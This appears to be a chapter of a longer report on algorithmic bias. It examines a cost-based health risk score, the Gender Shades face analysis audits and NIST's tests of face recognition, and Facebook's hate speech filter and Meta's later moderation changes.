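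The two sides then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. They planned to work together, without pay, to put better health measures into a later version. The paper appeared before any such release, so the 84% reduction had been shown only in an experiment.

Other products may have changed less. Obermeyer told the senators in 2024 that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, though he gave no count, and that many developers sold cost predictors as predictors of "health needs". He also argued that poorer, rural and less-educated patients would be affected in the same way, since they too get less care than they need, but the study had compared only Black and White patients. He proposed that public insurance programmes such as Medicare, which covers older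 and disabled Americans, use their power as buyers by paying only for algorithms that predict what their developers say they predict, and do so accurately for protected groups.

### The payer's defence

Optum, the UnitedHealth business behind the product, thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Healthcare Finance News. UnitedHealth also described the score as "just one of many data elements", according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

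Predicting cost is a legitimate aim for a payer such as an insurer, which has to forecast its spending to set premiums. Overstating some patients' costs to reflect their needs would make that forecast worse. But the hospital was using the score to choose patients for care, and total cost was a doubtful target for that purpose, even financially. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programmes reduce some costs, mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, but increase spending on primary care and help at home.

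A payer who wants savings should therefore care most about avoidable costs. The algorithm trained on avoidable costs found 21.5% of them, compared with 18.7% for the one trained on total cost, and it selected more Black patients. The algorithm trained on chronic conditions found 18.2%, almost as much as the one trained on total cost. So the payer had little financial reason to prefer total cost. None of these figures show who would benefit most from the programme. The researchers, like the health systems, assumed it was the people with the greatest needs.

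The "many data elements" made little difference either. Doctors had other information about their patients, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from each score band, at the same rates as the doctors, would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

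The strongest evidence for the payer's side comes from a competing product. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, examined two scores that also predict cost but deliberately leave out patients' past costs. They compared 135,247 Black Medicare patients with the same number of White patients of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores on one model, both groups averaged 22.1 chronic conditions, and the model's cost predictions were accurate to within 0.2% for both groups. That score passed both tests, so a cost target doesn't always produce a racial gap.

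However, Milliman was testing its own product, and it counted only conditions that doctors had recorded. The report acknowledges that this misses undiagnosed illness, which may be more common in one group. Milliman also had no laboratory results to show how severe the conditions were.

Predicting cost is easier to justify when the score determines payments. Medicare uses such scores to pay insurers more for sicker members. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025), a study of 4.4 million beneficiaries, adjusted the formula to meet fair spending targets for minority groups without worsening its overall fit to spending. A payer can keep spending as its measure without treating past underspending as the right amount.

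### Later tests and American rules

Later work supports the diagnosis. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) re-audits the same case with two simple models that differ only in their target. Changing the target from cost to health reduced the racial gap by 0.47 chronic conditions, in a population averaging 1.35. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for comparing targets that needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, so a developer could run such a check before building anything.

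The US Department of Health and Human Services cited the Obermeyer study in a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health programmes. The rule covers tools that support decisions about patient care, including risk assessment tools, but not billing or administrative tools unrelated to those decisions. The same score could therefore be covered when it is used to select patients but not when it is used to forecast a budget.

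The rule applies to the hospitals and insurers that use a tool. Under its text, in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, they must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with input variables that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then try to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. But the racial gap in this case came from the target, and race was not an input. A hospital would have had to identify the score anyway, because the score used age and sex. A tool that used only diagnoses and past costs could be missed by this search, though the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply. In a letter on AI, HHS suggested four ways to look for risks, such as reading medical journals and asking vendors about input variables, but it did not suggest asking what the tool predicts.

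Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, although the American College of Radiology reported that a reorganisation and changing priorities had made HHS's enforcement plans less clear. A federal court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions that October, and HHS (2026) has confirmed that the other provisions remain in force.

In July 2026, however, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact is an unequal effect, whether or not anyone intended it, such as when a risk score that leaves out race still ranks Black patients below others who are equally sick. HHS will now treat statistics showing such an effect only as possible evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557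 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital might argue that an unintended gap no longer violates either law.

### From less spending to less care

In the invented example, the hospital spends $32,000 a year on a White patient with four conditions and $25,600 on an equally ill Black patient, a gap of $6,400. If a place in the programme is worth $5,000 of extra care and only the White patient gets one, the gap grows to $11,400. The Black patient misses the extra care because they received less ordinary care before, so the gap compounds in the strict sense. The real score worked the same way, using one year's spending to help allocate the next year's care.

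The disadvantage that widens here is in the care that equally sick people receive. Tracking only the Black share of programme places would not reveal it, because that share was higher than the Black share of patients. The study does not show that the gap in health itself grew, because it did not follow the patients who missed out. A patient who is initially left out may later score high enough for the programme if neglected diabetes leads to expensive emergency visits and dialysis, but by then the damage the programme is meant to prevent has already happened.

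## Face analysis companies after public criticism

Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the health risk score they tested, and they worked with its developer to repair it. Two researchers who tested face analysis software in 2017 instead named the companies and published each one's error rates. One of them helped test the same products again the following year. Comparing the two tests helps show what a company does after a bad headline, which product teams could only guess at when they imagined one.

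Face analysis software estimates traits such as age or gender from a photograph of a person. Face recognition software identifies the person, or checks whether two photographs show the same person. People often confused the two in the public debate, but analysis and recognition software fail in different ways.

### The 2018 audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three programs that label a face as female or male. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) sold them to software developers as part of larger face analysis services. The companies' documentation included no accuracy figures on the standard gender tests.

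Those standard tests would have hidden the problem anyway. In one common set of photographs, from the US government, 79.6% of the people were light-skinned and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In another common set, 86.2% were light-skinned. So the researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. They then divided the people into four subgroups by skin type and gender. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

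The overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 10.0% for Face++ and 12.1% for IBM. No program's error rate exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. Microsoft's program was wrong about 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, roughly half its error rate for darker-skinned women.

The African portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the Nordic ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately because its portraits were consistent and its parliament has both lighter- and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on the South African men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. The portraits showed people facing the camera in good light, so error rates on ordinary snapshots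 were probably higher.

### The retest

The researchers sent their paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii after about 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) ran the same portraits through the new versions in August 2018. It also added two companies, Amazon and a small face recognition firm called Kairos.

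| Company | Named in first audit | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error, lighter-skinned men, 2018 | Overall error, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

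At the named companies, the error rate fell by 9.7 to 18.7 percentage points for women overall and by at most 5.2 points for men. It fell by 12.0 to 14.2 points for darker-skinned people and by at most 3.9 points for lighter-skinned people. The largest drop was for darker-skinned women, at 17.7 to 30.4 points. Few fairness assessments include measurements from two dates, and these show disparities shrinking rather than compounding. The gap between the best- and worst-served subgroups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft and from 34.4 to 16.7 points at IBM.

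The choice of photographs also affected how much the repair seemed to help overall. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the parliamentary set, so Microsoft's 19.3-point improvement for them accounts for about 4.1 points of its 5.7-point overall gain. On the government set, where they made up 4.4%, the same improvement would have changed the overall figure by only 0.8 points.

IBM disputed how much error remained. When it repeated the audit itself, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 16.97% Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only the cases in which its program was more than 99% confident, which excluded many of the faces that were difficult to classify. The independent retest also had a limitation, since it excluded any face the software failed to detect.

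### Did being named make the difference?

In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, performed much as the named companies had in 2017. Their error rates for darker-skinned women were 22.5% and 31.4%, within the earlier range of 20.8% to 34.7%. If better methods or larger photo collections had improved the whole industry over that year, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. The named companies also made their largest gains for darker-skinned women, the subgroup the audit had singled out, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates. Competition could explain how quickly the three named companies improved, because none of them would want to be the last to fix the problem.

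The founder of Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit, saying that the issue mattered to him personally as a minority founder in the field. The company's program still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Expressing sympathy may not be enough if a company doesn't also publish its own error rates, although Kairos may have been partway through fixing its program.

The comparison can't establish whether public criticism led the named companies to improve, mainly because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% then, it would have fallen by 18.6 points, more than IBM's did. The researchers also didn't pick the companies at random. Buolamwini and Gebru chose large sellers with public demonstrations of their software. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its product, and Kairos because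 it had already joined the discussion. Five companies are too few to average out such differences, and the named ones may have been planning an update anyway.

The companies may also have prepared for the test. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but the paper contained enough information for anyone to collect them again. A program tuned to those 1,270 parliamentarians might do worse on other faces, and the retest used no new ones. Still, two companies cited the criticism and all three acted within seven months, so being named probably had some effect, though its size is unknown.

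### Groups and functions outside the audit

The audit did not cover age or disability. It used the companies' two gender labels, which the researchers assigned to the portraits based on names, titles and appearance. The companies didn't explain whether their programs were meant to detect sex or gender identity. Because the test had only two labels, a program could score perfectly on it and still mislabel every non-binary person and many transgender people.

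The audit also did not cover face recognition, the technology that border officers and police use. Tepper (2020) reports in *IBM, Amazon's Facial Recognition Action Draws Praise, Skepticism* that Raji herself had waited in front of American border control's face scanners at least three times, and updating a gender classifier would not have shortened those waits.

In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested recognition software on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. It measured false negatives, in which the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, and false positives, in which it matches two different people. A false negative often just means trying again to unlock a phone, while a false positive in a police search can put an innocent person on a list of suspects. When the software compared one photograph with another, false positives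 were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Many algorithms had such gaps, though not all. NIST also advised caution about drawing conclusions from earlier studies such as Buolamwini's, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of 'bias' in facial biometrics*.

The repairs created problems for other people. After the audit, IBM built a large and varied set of faces, called Diversity in Faces, from photographs on the image-sharing site Flickr. The photographs' licences allowed reuse, but the people who uploaded them could not have known that a company would use them to develop face recognition. Barocas and colleagues credit Gender Shades with changing the industry, and add that the debate it started showed the dangers of focusing only on performance gaps.

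### Whether to sell it at all

A company can't use an error rate to decide whether its product should exist. Police could use a perfectly accurate face search to identify everyone at a demonstration. Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 American police departments, which found that officers were more likely to stop African-Americans and run their faces through a search. If police search one group twice as often as another, a program with the same false positive rate for both groups will still produce twice as many wrong matches for the group searched more often.

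Several companies restricted their face recognition products in June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests. IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition and analysis software. It said it opposed uses such as mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Technology Decisions' *IBM drops face recognition products after BLM protests*. Two days later, on 10 June, Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its product, Rekognition. Amazon hoped this would give Congress time to make rules, according to Route Fifty's *IBM bows out of facial recognition market* (2020). Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until a federal law regulated the technology. VentureBeat's *IBM walked away from facial recognition. What about Amazon and Microsoft?* noted that Google had already said it had no plans to sell face recognition without further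 regulation.

These reasons were mostly about how customers might use the software. IBM's letter mentioned bias, but as something that sellers and users should test for and report. The audit had added to the pressure on the companies, since Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police. But the announcements came more than two years after the audit, and only when policing was in the news. Tepper attributes them to public worry about surveillance and privacy, which the pandemic had also increased.

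The companies' first promises also varied with how much revenue they stood to lose. Route Fifty reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled most of the market, and VentureBeat reported that IBM had already withdrawn face detection from one public service in 2019. IBM left the market permanently. Amazon, which PRNEWS's *Face, Off* described as by far the biggest supplier of such technology to police, at first promised only a one-year ban, though in May 2021 it extended the ban until further notice. Three or four companies are weak evidence of a pattern, and Amazon's extension weakens it further, but the first promises are what one would expect if companies weigh publicity against revenue.

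### The gaps that remain

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, is a running comparison of how face recognition algorithms treat different groups. It sets one threshold for each algorithm, the similarity score above which the algorithm declares a match. It then compares photographs of different people who share a sex, an age band and a region of birth. Two sexes, five age bands and five regions make 50 groups, and the table gives the ratio between the worst and best groups' results.

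NIST's account of the causes suggests why some gaps are harder to close than others. False negatives depend heavily on picture quality. Poor lighting causes more of them for people with dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height causes them for people who are very tall or very short. Better equipment can help with both. False positive rates differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, because an algorithm may generally give pairs of strangers from one group higher similarity scores than pairs from another. One possible cause is too few faces from that group in the training data.

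A slide in *Face Recognition*, a June 2026 talk by a NIST scientist (Grother, 2026), gives newer figures for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics. The threshold was set to allow about one false match in 33,000 overall. Among men aged 20 to 35, the algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of different men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 pairs of different men born in Ghana, a rate more than 15 times as high.

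Searching a whole database gives many more chances of a false match. In another example from the talk, the false positive rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. At these rates, 16,000 searches per group for people who were not in the database would produce 1,000 false alarms for the women and about 12 for the men. According to NIST, the problem is worse when the database holds many people from the affected group.

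Age also affects accuracy. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, which sells face search to police, was tested on finding people whose database photograph was at least ten years old. Among people who had been 12 to 15 in that photograph, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. It did best with people who had been between 30 and 60. Some of the errors with teenagers are unavoidable because their faces change quickly, but other algorithms did much better.

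Face recognition has become far more accurate since 2017, and NIST expects the best algorithms, which make fewer errors overall, to have smaller gaps too. It is harder to say whether the gaps have narrowed in proportion, because the 2019 ratios describe one-to-one comparisons across many algorithms, while the 80-fold difference comes from a single example of a database search.

### What publicity reached

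The fall in errors for darker-skinned women is good evidence that publicity can correct neglect. The companies fixed the problem within months, so technical difficulty had not been the obstacle. The criticism may also have had a wider effect. NIST had tested face recognition for decades before its 2019 report broke down commercial algorithms' results by race, sex, age and country of birth. Its tables now cover many more groups than the four in the audit, and sellers pay attention to them. In 2022 the French company Idemia advertised that its algorithm ranked first for fairness among the 100 most accurate, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*.

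Idemia's advertisement also supports the less flattering reading, that companies work on the problems the public can see. A seller can earn a place in NIST's ranking by working equally well for people from different regions, but not for people with facial disfigurements or people who have changed gender, because the tables don't include them. The 2018 retest fits this reading too, since the largest gains came on a published measure, for a published subgroup, at companies the press had named. A company looking for neglected groups on its own initiative would presumably have checked its other functions as well, but how far any of these companies did so is not public.

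On balance, the evidence favours a combination of the two. Publicity helped the people it reached, and it reached them because two researchers had the skill to build a test and the product was one that anyone could buy. Often the product is not for sale to everyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a mistaken face match. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not.

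Differences in error rates between groups are harder to notice than a wrongful arrest, which leaves a record and a victim who can talk to reporters. The Rite Aid pharmacy chain used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted and sometimes banned customers because of false matches. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. No single customer could see that false matches were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Federal regulators noted that difference when they barred the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

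## Facebook's hate speech filter and its race-neutral rule

Outsiders had to discover the gaps in face analysis, but Facebook's own researchers studied which hate speech its software removed. After two years of work, they were ready by December 2019 to show executives that its removals were concentrated on the less harmful kind. The executives rejected most of the proposed fix, even though they had the measured evidence that managers had demanded from product teams in Madaio and colleagues' study.

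The fullest account is a November 2021 Washington Post article by Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg. It draws on internal documents and anonymous interviews with people familiar with the debate.

### What the software removed

Facebook introduced hate speech detection software in 2015 and said in 2019 that the software proactively caught more than 80% of hate speech. From mid-2019 the company also let the software delete posts before a human reviewer had seen them, according to Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*. They describe the detection rate as a share of the comments that the company had determined were hate speech. The rate leaves out hate speech that nobody identified and counts a mild insult as much as a vicious one.

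The researchers called their project "worst of the worst". In 2019 they asked more than 10,000 Facebook users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users judged most harmful, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and White people. The researchers expected resistance from the company's leaders, who had a reputation for appeasing the right, so they also sought the views of White conservatives in Southern states and found that the results held.

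In 2019, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful attacked four groups: Black people, Muslims, LGBTQ people and Jews. But according to an internal document from April 2020, contempt, disgust and claims of inferiority aimed at White people and men made up roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal. An employee's chart from June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, listed the three derogatory terms that the software removed most: "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker".

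The software also deleted posts in which Black users described racism, because such posts often criticise White people. Dwoskin and colleagues spoke to Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page with 10,000 members and had learned to type "wipipo" instead of "white". The software could therefore harm Black users both by leaving up attacks on them and by removing their complaints. Facebook did not collect information on whether some groups had more posts removed than others.

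### How an equal rule protects people unequally

Facebook's rules were "race-blind", so an insult to White people broke them just as an insult to Black people did. The researchers found that the software was better at catching common, mild insults such as "men are pigs" than rarer, more harmful attacks. The company had also barred the software from automatically deleting many slurs because the software couldn't reliably distinguish attacks from friendly use within a community.

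Suppose, using invented figures, that users post 20,000 mild insults and 10,000 severe attacks, and that each severe attack does ten times the harm of a mild insult. The mild insults use a few stock phrases, so the software catches 90% of them, or 18,000. The severe attacks use slurs, pictures and coded language, and the software catches 20% of them, or 2,000. Mild insults then make up 90% of the removals, although severe attacks do five-sixths of the harm. This can happen without anyone deciding to favour the targets of mild insults, if the company applies one rule and lets the software enforce it where that is easiest.

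This resembles the second heuristic in the workshops, which was to start with whatever is easy to test or repair, except that here the software did the selecting.

### What the executives approved

The researchers proposed that the software automatically remove hate speech against only five groups: Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ and multiracial people. It would still delete direct threats of violence against anyone. Users could report any other post for a moderator to review, and the researchers hoped to add more groups once they had retrained the software.

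Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy, and other executives reviewed the plan in February 2020 and rejected its most substantive parts. Three people told Dwoskin and colleagues that the executives thought the plan protected too few groups and would expose the company to criticism. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might object because they regarded hatred of transgender people as an expression of opinion.

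Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said Kaplan had objected because the software would no longer delete some hate speech. Stone said the company had adopted parts of the project, and that adopting all of it would have meant fewer automatic removals of content such as claims that women are inferior or expressions of contempt for multiracial people. The objection about women is sound, since the plan left them out. The example of multiracial people is puzzling, because they were among the five groups. Perhaps the plan covered only some kinds of attack on them, but the reporting doesn't make this clear.

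The executives did approve one part, and the software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about White people, men and Americans. These comments still broke the rules, and users could report them. Engineers announced the change to a small internal group in October 2020, and it led to about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. The company also gave types of attack numerical severity scores, so that "Gay people are disgusting" ranked above "Men are pigs" for automatic removal.

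The table applies three policies to the invented example. The last row assumes that retraining raises the share of severe attacks the software catches from 20% to 50%.

| Policy | Mild insults removed | Severe attacks removed | Severe share of removals | Share of harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | 18,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 32% |
| Stop removing mild insults | 0 | 2,000 | 100% | 17% |
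| Stop, and retrain for severe attacks | 0 | 5,000 | 100% | 42% |

Dropping the mild insults makes the mix of removals look far better without catching any additional severe attacks. It would also reduce mistaken removals of posts about racism, a benefit the table doesn't show. But the targets of severe attacks gain protection only if the company also improves the software. Facebook said in 2020 that the project was still in its early stages and that the company had focused its technology on the most serious hate speech. Neither article gives detection rates by target before and after the change.

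The 90% figure also needs some caution. Facebook's parent, Meta, acted on 3.4 million hateful items in its first figures after a January 2025 policy change, the lowest number since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. If that is a quarterly count, the company acted on more than 37,000 items a day in 2020. If 90% of those items had been attacks on White people and men, no longer removing them would have cut the total by over 33,000 a day, but the reported drop was 10,000. Either the 90% described only some removals, or Facebook kept removing some of those attacks.

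### A team assigned to bias

Facebook's Responsible AI team was a central group that also did this kind of work. In *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, an investigation for MIT Technology Review, Hao (2021) describes how the team came to concentrate on bias rather than on what the company's ranking software promoted.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had spread machine learning across the company, started the team in April 2018 with five people. Its broad assignment was to study how Facebook's algorithms affected society. One early idea was to detect comments expressing extreme views and hide them by default. Former employees said it was hard to get funding or support for work that didn't help growth.

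In late August 2018, President Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook and other platforms of suppressing conservatives. Three weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, met Quiñonero for the first time since the team began and asked how to remove bias from the company's moderation models. Bias became the team's top priority, and the team got more staff and money. It built Fairness Flow, a tool for disaggregated evaluation. The tool was useful because Facebook was running thousands of models and had tested almost none of them for bias.

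Quiñonero's team was not responsible for ranking. Facebook tested each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if it reduced likes, comments, shares and other engagement too much. Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that posts attract more engagement the closer they come to breaking the rules. Quiñonero told Hao that his team could not study everything and that ranking was other teams' job, but Hao found no team with a mandate to limit misinformation by changing recommendations. A spokesperson replied that the work was spread across the teams with the relevant expertise.

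Even on bias, the team couldn't require anyone to act. Testing was largely optional, and pay incentives still depended on engagement and growth. Staff also disagreed about what made a model fair. Suppose two groups each write 10,000 posts, and 200 of group A's and 100 of group B's contain false medical claims. A detector that catches 80% of these posts in each group flags 160 from A and 80 from B. Under the team's guidelines, this detector would have counted as fair, because the group that posts more misinformation should lose more posts.

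Members of Kaplan's policy team took fairness to mean that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals. In the example, this would mean sparing 80 of group A's false posts. A former researcher said the team had once blocked a medical misinformation detector on these grounds because it reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. Kaplan's spokesman denied any pattern and said reporters had mischaracterised individual cases. He declined to comment on the record about retraining the misinformation models. According to a correction to the article, Kaplan had not used Fairness Flow himself.

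### Who decides what an error costs

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), whose fourteen authors include Quiñonero, describes the Responsible AI team's own method. It separates questions into three levels. Product questions concern what a system is for and whose interests it serves. Policy questions concern the rules, such as whether a ban on harassment accounts for what particular groups experience. Implementation questions concern measuring whether software and human reviewers apply the rules as intended to every group.

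The paper treats each deletion as a trade between two errors. Deleting a harmless post costs its author something, and leaving up a harmful one costs its readers something. Let c be the cost of the second error divided by the cost of the first, and let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules. Deleting the post has an expected cost of 1 − p, and leaving it up has an expected cost of c × p. Deletion is the cheaper choice when

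p > 1 / (1 + c)

If deleting a harmless post is as bad as missing a harmful one, the software should delete posts that are more than 50% likely to break the rules. If missing a harmful post is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%. If deleting a harmless post is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 91%.

The formula doesn't contain the group's share of harmful posts, so two groups should face the same threshold if each kind of error is equally harmful for both, even when one group's posts break the rules more often. Bakalar and colleagues prefer this to equal error rates, which depend heavily on easy cases. For example, someone could flood the platform with crude harassment that counts among one group's posts and that the software always catches. The group's rate of missed posts would fall, and a system designed to equalise those rates would then have to become more lenient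 towards the group's other posts.

A single threshold for all attacks treats errors as equally harmful, but Facebook's own survey suggested they were not, since users said that some attacks did much more harm than others. By the paper's reasoning, executives were free to choose a single threshold, but that would be a policy decision about values rather than a technical default, even if they called the rule neutral.

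A lower threshold can also harm the people the filter is supposed to protect. Suppose members of a group use a slur among themselves, and 30% of all posts containing it are attacks. With c = 4, the software should delete every post containing the slur, because 30% is above the 20% threshold. Out of every 100 such posts, it would remove 30 attacks and 70 harmless posts, many of them written by members of the group. Better detection would help them both as targets and as authors, whereas moving the threshold only reduces one harm by increasing the other.

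The paper uses harassment as its example but leaves open which groups a policy should protect and how to weigh the errors. Separating the levels shows who must answer each question, but it also gives a measurement team a defensible reason to stop at the third level. A ranking system that promotes inflammatory posts to everyone with equal accuracy would pass an implementation test. The paper says that addressing unfairness in a product's goals may require its leaders to reallocate resources.

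Bakalar and colleagues say that privacy concerns sometimes left the team without the data to compare certain groups, even on problems within its remit. Yet Hao reports that Facebook attached about 200 traits to each user's profile, including race and political leaning, and that some of these were estimated. Kaplan's team used such traits to check how moderation would affect people who engaged with conservative content. If Hao's account is right, the company could run a disaggregated evaluation when an influential group complained.

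### Motive and outcome

Hao attributes all of this to Zuckerberg's desire for growth. Work on bias helped the company avoid regulation and accusations from Republicans, while changes to ranking would have reduced engagement. Facebook rejected this and said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

The timing supports Hao on one point, because the team had few resources for months and gained them soon after a political attack. But Quiñonero had been reading about algorithmic fairness before then, and the lack of testing was a problem whatever Zuckerberg's reasons for addressing it. Former employees can reliably report what the company paid people to do and which projects it stopped, but not whether it acted mainly for commercial or moral reasons.

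The motive for the hate speech decision is even less clear. The document prepared for Kaplan proves that staff raised conservative reactions with him, but not that these determined his vote. He and the others also seem unlikely to have approved the change simply to appease conservatives, since it withdrew automatic protection from White people, men and Americans. Employees had protested and advertisers had organised a boycott over civil rights before engineers announced the change, so their pressure may have contributed to it.

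Facebook's interest in growth was also a reason to protect Black users. Internal research in 2017 found that Black and Hispanic users were the most engaged groups on the platform, and executives worried that Black users would leave over how the company enforced its hate speech rules. In early 2021, a company report put the number of Black adults using Facebook each month at 17.3 million, down 2.7% in one month. The documents published so far don't show why executives gave more weight to one commercial risk than to the other, so an explanation based on growth alone is incomplete.

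The outcome is better documented than the motive. Facebook confirmed that it had adopted only parts of the plan, and it didn't dispute the main findings about what its software removed. The sources claim that this partial adoption left minorities more likely to encounter racist abuse, which compares the approved change with a full plan that nobody tried. The claim is plausible, but without before-and-after figures for each group, it doesn't establish compounding.

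### Less automatic removal for everyone

In January 2025 Meta stopped using software to search for most hateful posts and began to wait for users to report them. It kept automatic removal for the most serious material, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation. The change ended automatic removal of hateful posts against nearly all groups. In 2020 the researchers had wanted to focus automatic removal on protecting the groups that suffered the worst attacks.

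The company also loosened the rules themselves. Meta told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism that its rules now allow statements such as "immigrants are criminals" and "Black people are more violent than whites" (Maguire, 2026, *Meta documents on allowed 'offensive' speech scrutinized at Australian inquiry*). Meta says it distinguishes offensive speech from speech likely to cause harm offline.

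This time, Zuckerberg himself cited a political influence. Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* that he named "recent elections" as a catalyst. It remains unclear whether he was responding to voters' views or to the new government's power over his company.

Meta said it made the change because its software deleted too many harmless posts. Benjamin Good, its global director of core policy, told the commission that Jewish users had lost posts in which they spoke out against antisemitism. Black users had made a very similar complaint five years earlier, so the people whom hate speech rules protect can also gain from fewer automatic deletions. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, was encouraged that Meta recognised its mistakes, which included censoring LGBTQ content. But it criticised the company for applying its new tolerance selectively,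 particularly to speech against LGBTQ people.

Facebook acted on 5.8 million hateful items in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. On Instagram the number fell from 7.4 million to 2 million, Information Age reported. When the commissioner asked Good for a plausible explanation of Facebook's drop, he replied, "I truly don't know". Looser rules, less searching or fewer hateful posts would each produce a drop.

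Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. A company can achieve that by enforcing less. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of enforcement on Facebook at around 91%, which implies that about 9% of removals are wrong. If that rate was the same before and after the change, a fall in removals from 5.8 million to 1.2 million would cut mistaken removals by 79%, from 522,000 to 108,000. The comparison is rough because Meta's claim isn't limited to hate speech. Meta began publishing precision only after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether its software became more accurate or just removed less content.

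### Did people see more abuse?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared Facebook comments to 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives in the six months before and the six months after the change. Ynetnews reported in *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* that threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that hateful comments rose from about 6,900 to 30,000.

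The group used AI models to classify the comments, with about 79% accuracy. If the error rate stayed constant, it would not produce a fourfold rise. Political change might explain part of the rise, since a new president took office in the same month and members of Congress may have attracted more comments of every kind. Members of Congress are also unusual users, so the figures are weak evidence of what happened to anyone else.

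Meta answered that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase during 2025, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Prevalence is the company's estimate of how often rule-breaking content appears on its platform, and Good put it at roughly 0.02% for hateful conduct. But when a company permits a statement it used to ban, that statement no longer counts, so users could see more attacks on immigrants while prevalence stayed the same.

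Prevalence is also an average over all users, so it may barely change even when a small group sees a sharp rise in abuse. Meta's claim and the campaign group's can therefore both be true.

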